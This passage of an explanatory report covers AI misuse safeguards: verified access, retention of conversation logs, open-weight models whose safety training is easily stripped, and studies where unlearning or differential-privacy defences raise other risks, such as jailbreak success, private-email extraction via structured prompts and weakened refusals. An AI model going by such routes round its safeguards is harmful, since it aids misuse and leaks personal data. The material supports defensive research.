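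Verified access addresses this by lowering the initial probability that a user is malicious. In the earlier example, where one account in 10,000 was malicious, 15 suspicious requests raised the probability of malice to 77 percent. If only one verified professional in a million is malicious, the same requests raise it to about 3 percent. Anthropic applies this idea to cybersecurity. According to Guru and colleagues, its most capable models block some requests for everyone, such as help with developing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. For requests that both attackers and defenders might send, Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program so that defenders can continue their work.

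Verification gives thieves a reason to steal a professional's login, and it does not stop a professional who turns to crime. It also favours people with an employer or a professional body to vouch for them, so an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify.

### The price in privacy

A service that searches for patterns has to keep what people write, and stored conversations can leak. Some companies had avoided this risk through zero data retention, under which the model's provider deletes each request and answer after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that safety checks compatible with this arrangement examine each interaction separately.

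Anthropic ended the arrangement for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for requests and answers, with longer storage for flagged material or where the law requires it. Staff cannot read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them under controlled conditions, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. These rules reduce the risk of employees reading conversations out of curiosity, but the conversations are still stored for 30 days.

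Many customers in regulated industries could not accept this, because a bank or a law firm, for example, may have strict rules about who can see a client's information. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise and a temporary return to zero retention for eligible customers. Under the compromise, customers will be able to keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software will search recent activity for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff will review them.

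This should work well against a thief with a stolen password or an employee acting alone, because the customer wants to catch both. It would work badly if the customer's managers were behind the misuse, since they would receive the warnings. Limiting the arrangement to well-known, regulated companies makes misuse by managers less likely.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions while keeping its promise of zero retention. The system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. This protects customers' privacy better than a full log, but gives investigators less information for deciding whether an alarm is false.

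### Models that people run themselves

All these checks work only when users reach the model through a service that someone else runs. The hospital uses an open-weight model, but its patients reach it through the hospital's service, so the hospital can screen their requests. Someone who downloads the same model and runs it at home needs no account, and nobody else logs their requests. They can also switch off any classifier that comes with the download.

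Copies of an open-weight model keep its safety training, but that training is easy to remove. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks in July 2026, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely interfered. Websites that host models can take down copies of a dangerous one, which may deter casual users, but anyone who already has the files can keep and share them.

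The remaining protection comes partly from open-weight models lagging behind closed ones. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

AISI had reached a similar figure with different tests and an earlier model, GLM-5.2. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require many steps, it matched one released almost seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it comes from fewer tests. CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models in cybersecurity.

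Safeguards on closed models can keep a new hacking ability away from most criminals at first, which gives defenders time to repair their systems. But if open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a comparable ability after that time. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will keep up with the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

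Developers can lengthen the delay by releasing a model in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking it as the top open-weight model, so the restriction gave defenders about two months at most. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but not yet delivered to users. Software companies can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, which protects users whichever model an attacker has.

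## When a defence against one harm changes another

A filter around a model may block the wrong request, but it leaves the model unchanged. Training changes the weights that produce all of the model's answers. So if the hospital trains its assistant to forget Anna Berg's history, that training may also change how the assistant responds to a request for a scam letter.

Testing one defence at a time can miss such a change. After the unlearning, the hospital's engineers would try again to extract Berg's history from the model. If they failed, they would probably consider the unlearning a success, and nobody would ask for the scam letter again.

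In *From Defender to Devil?*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects in 14 defended models that other researchers had released. In a revised version, *One Risk Down, Another Up*, they added 18 models they had made by applying six defences to each of three small models. They measured nine risks across safety, fairness and privacy.

| Heading | Measure | A high score means the model... | Kind of harm |
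|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Misuse | does not refuse harmful requests | Misuse |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | refuses harmless requests | None, but a cost of defences |
| Safety | Toxicity | writes abusive text after a jailbreak | Inappropriate output |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | agrees with stereotypes | Inappropriate output |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | fails to recognise stereotypes | Inappropriate output |
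| Fairness | Bias query | answers questions that invite prejudice | Inappropriate output |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | misjudges when sharing information is acceptable | Information leakage |
| Privacy | Privacy query | answers requests for private information | Information leakage |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | reveals memorized email addresses | Information leakage |

The headings fit the three harms only roughly, since "safety" covers misuse, abusive output and over-refusal. Some measures are also closer to actual harm than others. A model that reveals a memorized address has leaked information, but one that answers a multiple-choice question about privacy badly hasn't exposed anyone.

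The researchers compared each defended model with its undefended version on risks that the defence did not target, and ran each test five times. They classed a statistically significant increase in one of these risks as a conflict, a significant decrease as a synergy, and any other result as inconclusive.

Of 166 comparisons, 83 were conflicts, 45 were synergies and 38 were inconclusive. The defences therefore had a significant side effect in 77.1 percent of comparisons, and nearly two-thirds of those effects made another risk worse. If the defences had no side effects, chance would produce only about eight significant results.

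The same defence can reduce one harm and worsen another. When researchers used preference training to make a small Llama model safer, its agreement with stereotypes fell from 75.0 to 29.1 percent, but its privacy agreement score rose from 32.1 to 41.2 percent.

### Reading one result

One of the released models comes from *LLM-PBE* (2024), a set of privacy tests. Its developers trained Llama 2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, once with differential privacy and once without, then tried to extract personal details from both versions. Meng and colleagues tested the same two versions for other risks.

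| Measure | Ordinary training | Differential privacy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of personal details (the target) | 24.2% | 3.2% | −87% |
| Misuse | 72.8% | 85.1% | +17% |
| Bias query | 53.7% | 72.0% | +34% |
| Toxicity | 0.134 | 0.132 | −1% |

The relative change is the difference between the two scores divided by the first. For misuse, this is (85.1 − 72.8) / 72.8, or about 17 percent. The first version of the study gave the change as 45 percent, which matches the relative fall in refusals, from 27.2 to 14.9 percent. Both percentages describe the same result, so neither means much without the scores.

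The defence clearly worked against extraction. But even without it, the model failed to refuse most harmful requests, and with it the model lost nearly half of its few refusals. Another base model in the study refused almost everything harmful, with a misuse score of 2.4 percent. One unlearning method more than quadrupled that score, to 10.2 percent, though the model still refused about nine harmful requests in ten.

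### What direct questions miss

A defence against harmful answers can make a model leak more private information, and a tester who only asks direct questions can miss the change. Meng and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model Mistral 7B that its developers had trained to unlearn harmful answers. Its risk score when asked directly for private information was zero, the same as before the defence. But when the researchers tried to extract email addresses from a public collection of messages by employees of Enron, an American energy company, the share they recovered rose from 33.8 percent before the defence to 54.1 percent after it.

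The extraction test used structured prompts, some beginning with examples for the model to follow. A list of names and addresses that ends with a name but no address does not look like a request to invade someone's privacy, so the model may fill in the address even if it would refuse a direct question. The hospital's testers missed the leak of Anna Berg's history for the same reason.

The defence trained the model on harmful questions, so it is unlikely to have taught it any Enron addresses. It is more likely that the addresses were already in the weights and the training made them easier to extract.

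The same defence appears to work well against jailbreaks, its intended target. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) reported that, in tests on the next version of Mistral 7B, the defence cut the success rate of one jailbreak method from 84 to 1 percent and that of another from 76 to 14 percent. A developer who saw only these figures and the answers to direct privacy questions would have no reason to suspect a leak. The side effect does not occur in every model. Applying the defence to another model, Vicuna, left the extraction rate unchanged at 51.6 percent.

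### Neurons that affect two risks

To find a cause, Meng and colleagues looked at neurons, the units inside a model that each calculate one number as it processes text. They estimated a neuron's influence by raising its value from zero to its usual level in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the probability of a risky answer. They then looked for neurons that increase one risk and reduce another. For example, if a neuron makes stereotypes more likely but leaks of private information less likely, a fairness defence that lowers its value will make leaks more likely.

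The researchers found between 30 and 185 neurons that affect both risks in each of seven selected cases. To test whether these neurons cause the side effects, they reset them to their values from before the defence. In one case, unlearning private information had raised the probability of text associated with misuse from 23.8 to 30.9 percent. Resetting 83 neurons lowered it to 24.1 percent, reversing about 95 percent of the increase.

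Across the seven cases, resetting the neurons reversed between 22 and 95 percent of the change. Resetting the same number of other neurons, from the same layers and with similar activity, never reversed more than 9 percent on average. In six cases, resetting the chosen neurons reversed significantly more of the change. This is good evidence that they carry part of the effect, but in four cases more than 60 percent of the change remained. The experiment measured the probability of particular words, which is only a stand-in for the harm a full answer might do.

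The researchers' remedy is to freeze the conflicting neurons, so that training for the defence cannot alter them. They measured how much of the side effect this offset:

share offset = (risk with ordinary defence − risk with freezing) / (risk with ordinary defence − risk without defence)

Suppose a privacy defence raises a misuse score from 30 to 40 percent, but only to 36.5 percent with freezing. Freezing has offset 3.5 of the 10 points, or 35 percent of the increase. An offset above 100 percent means the other risk ends up lower than it was before the defence.

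In five chosen cases, freezing offset between 35 and 196 percent of the increase. The models' scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the undefended models' scores. The results are promising, but the researchers already knew which risk had increased in each case. A developer using the method has to know which side effects to look for, and needs test prompts for both risks to find the neurons.

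### How far the results reach

The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The study covers only defences that change the model, so its results do not apply to filters or account checks.

Most of these models received a single defence as a separate step, whereas large developers often train for several goals together. Training for them together should help developers notice conflicts, but conflicts can still occur. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, came from this kind of training.

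General damage to the models probably did not cause the side effects, because the largest drop on the general knowledge test among the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained themselves was 2.36 percentage points. The count of conflicts depends on which defences and measures they chose, so it does not mean that half of all side effects in real products are harmful.

A statistically significant effect can also be small. Some scores hardly varied between runs, and the first version of the study marked a rise of only 0.95 percent as significant. The five runs repeated the tests on one trained model, so they cannot show whether training the defence again would have the same side effect.

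At least one finding changed direction between versions of the paper. In the first version, unlearning harmful answers doubled the Mistral model's privacy agreement risk, but in the revised scores it reduced this risk from 45.8 to 33.4 percent. The broad conclusion that side effects are common is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model.

### Two defences in succession

A deployed model may need a second defence months after the first, for example when a patient asks a hospital to remove her data. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested defences applied one after another on six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Several of these researchers also worked on the earlier study, so this is not an independent check.

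One study applied six defences in 144 ordered pairs. In 57 pairs, the second defence reduced its own target risk but increased the risk that the first had reduced. On a small Llama model, for instance, preference training lowered the rate of harmful answers from 65.4 to 46.7 percent. Unlearning then cut the privacy risk score from 0.70 to 0.06, but raised the rate of harmful answers to 51.0 percent, reversing 23 percent of the earlier reduction.

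The order mattered:

| First defence | Pairs with a conflict |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 30 of 48 |
| Safety | 18 of 48 |
| Privacy | 9 of 48 |

These figures are too weak to support a rule that developers should always start with privacy. The researchers trained each pair only once and counted any increase as a conflict, however small. One of the nine conflicts in the last row was a rise in the privacy score from 0.0309 to 0.0312.

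When adversarial training was applied after either of the two fairness defences, it undid between 19 and 72 percent of the fairness gain in all six models. Its learning rate was at least ten times that of any other defence, so it may have changed the weights more at each step. A lower learning rate might undo less of the gain.

*Defenses at Odds* also proposes a remedy, a penalty during the second round of training that discourages changes that push the model's internal numbers back towards where they were before the first defence. In six chosen conflicts, the penalty removed almost all of the damage to the earlier defence and kept about 97 percent or more of the later one's benefit. Measuring both is a better test of a remedy than measuring only the damage, because a later defence that changed nothing would also do no damage.

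### Privacy training and small groups

Differential privacy can also affect some people more than others. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) identifies uneven clipping as the main reason. Unusual records tend to have the longest gradients, so clipping shortens those gradients the most.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 95 ordinary notes with gradients of length 1 and five notes about a rare disease with gradients of length 5. Before clipping, the five notes supply 25 of the 120 units of total gradient length, or 21 percent. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 cuts their share to 5 percent. The random noise that private training adds can then hide what remains of their contribution, and the model may serve those five patients worse.

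Training a model to serve a small group better can weaken that group's privacy. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, training that gives more weight to under-represented people can also make the model memorize their records more strongly, which makes membership inference easier.

Private training does not always harm small groups more than large ones. Demelius (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found that a group can lose more than others on one measure of performance but not on another. Choosing training settings for the private model often gave a better balance but did not reliably remove the inequality. Trying many settings also weakens the privacy guarantee. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) found that in image generators, small groups sometimes lost more quality, but that group size did not fully explain the differences.

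For language models, the best evidence comes from *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026), which compares ordinary Gemma models with VaultGemma, a Google model trained with differential privacy. The table shows how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its alternative. A score of 50 means no overall preference.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size |
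|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 62.6 | 64.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| WinoBias, pronouns and occupations | 50.3 | 58.8 |

VaultGemma showed less preference for stereotypes on all three tests. One explanation is that private training weakens the associations behind them. Another is that VaultGemma is less capable, since the smallest GPT-2 also preferred stereotypes less often than the largest. But VaultGemma was almost as good as Gemma 3 at telling meaningful sentences from meaningless ones in StereoSet, so it was not choosing at random.

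The advantage did not reliably extend to text the models wrote themselves. In one test, 3.0 percent of VaultGemma's continuations of prompts about Black people were toxic, compared with 5.3 percent for Gemma 3. But VaultGemma's tone differed more between text about men and text about women. Its accuracy on a question-answering test was close to guessing, so its apparent lack of bias there was meaningless.

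These results are compatible with the finding that a privately trained Llama model answered more questions inviting prejudice. Tenorio and colleagues tested a model's preferences between sentences, while the Llama test recorded whether a model declined to answer, so private training could weaken both stereotypes and refusals.

### Ordinary training can weaken refusals too

Training that is not meant as a defence can also affect a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which harmless training examples weakened a model's safety, and notes that the choice of examples matters. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that training speech-processing models on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10 percent to as much as 87 percent. This is a worst case, because the researchers used a filter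 to choose the recordings.

Any further training, not just a defence, might have had the same effect. Meng and colleagues checked this in four cases by giving the undefended model the same amount of training on school maths problems. In two cases, the maths training reduced the risk that the defence had increased. In the other two, it raised the risk by less than the defence did. For one Gemma model, misuse rose by 56 percent after a fairness defence and by 20 percent after the maths training.

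The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the defences had effects of their own. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained two of the same models on the same collection of maths problems and found that they became substantially less safe. The outcome probably depends on how long and how strongly the developer trains the model.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may make a model refuse less without removing its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. In those whose refusals had weakened, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal numbers could still separate the two kinds of request. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a similar explanation, in which harmless training disrupts the mechanism that turns the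 detection of harm into a refusal. If so, it should be possible to restore the lost refusals without teaching the model again what is harmful.

This matters if the hospital trains its assistant on a new year of clinical notes. The notes contain no examples of refusing to write scam letters, so the assistant may become more willing to write them. A probe might still flag the request, but the engineers would have to check that the probe works on the retrained model. They would also need to repeat the tests for Berg's history and for the patient with chest pain, even though the new training wasn't meant to change how the assistant behaves in either case.
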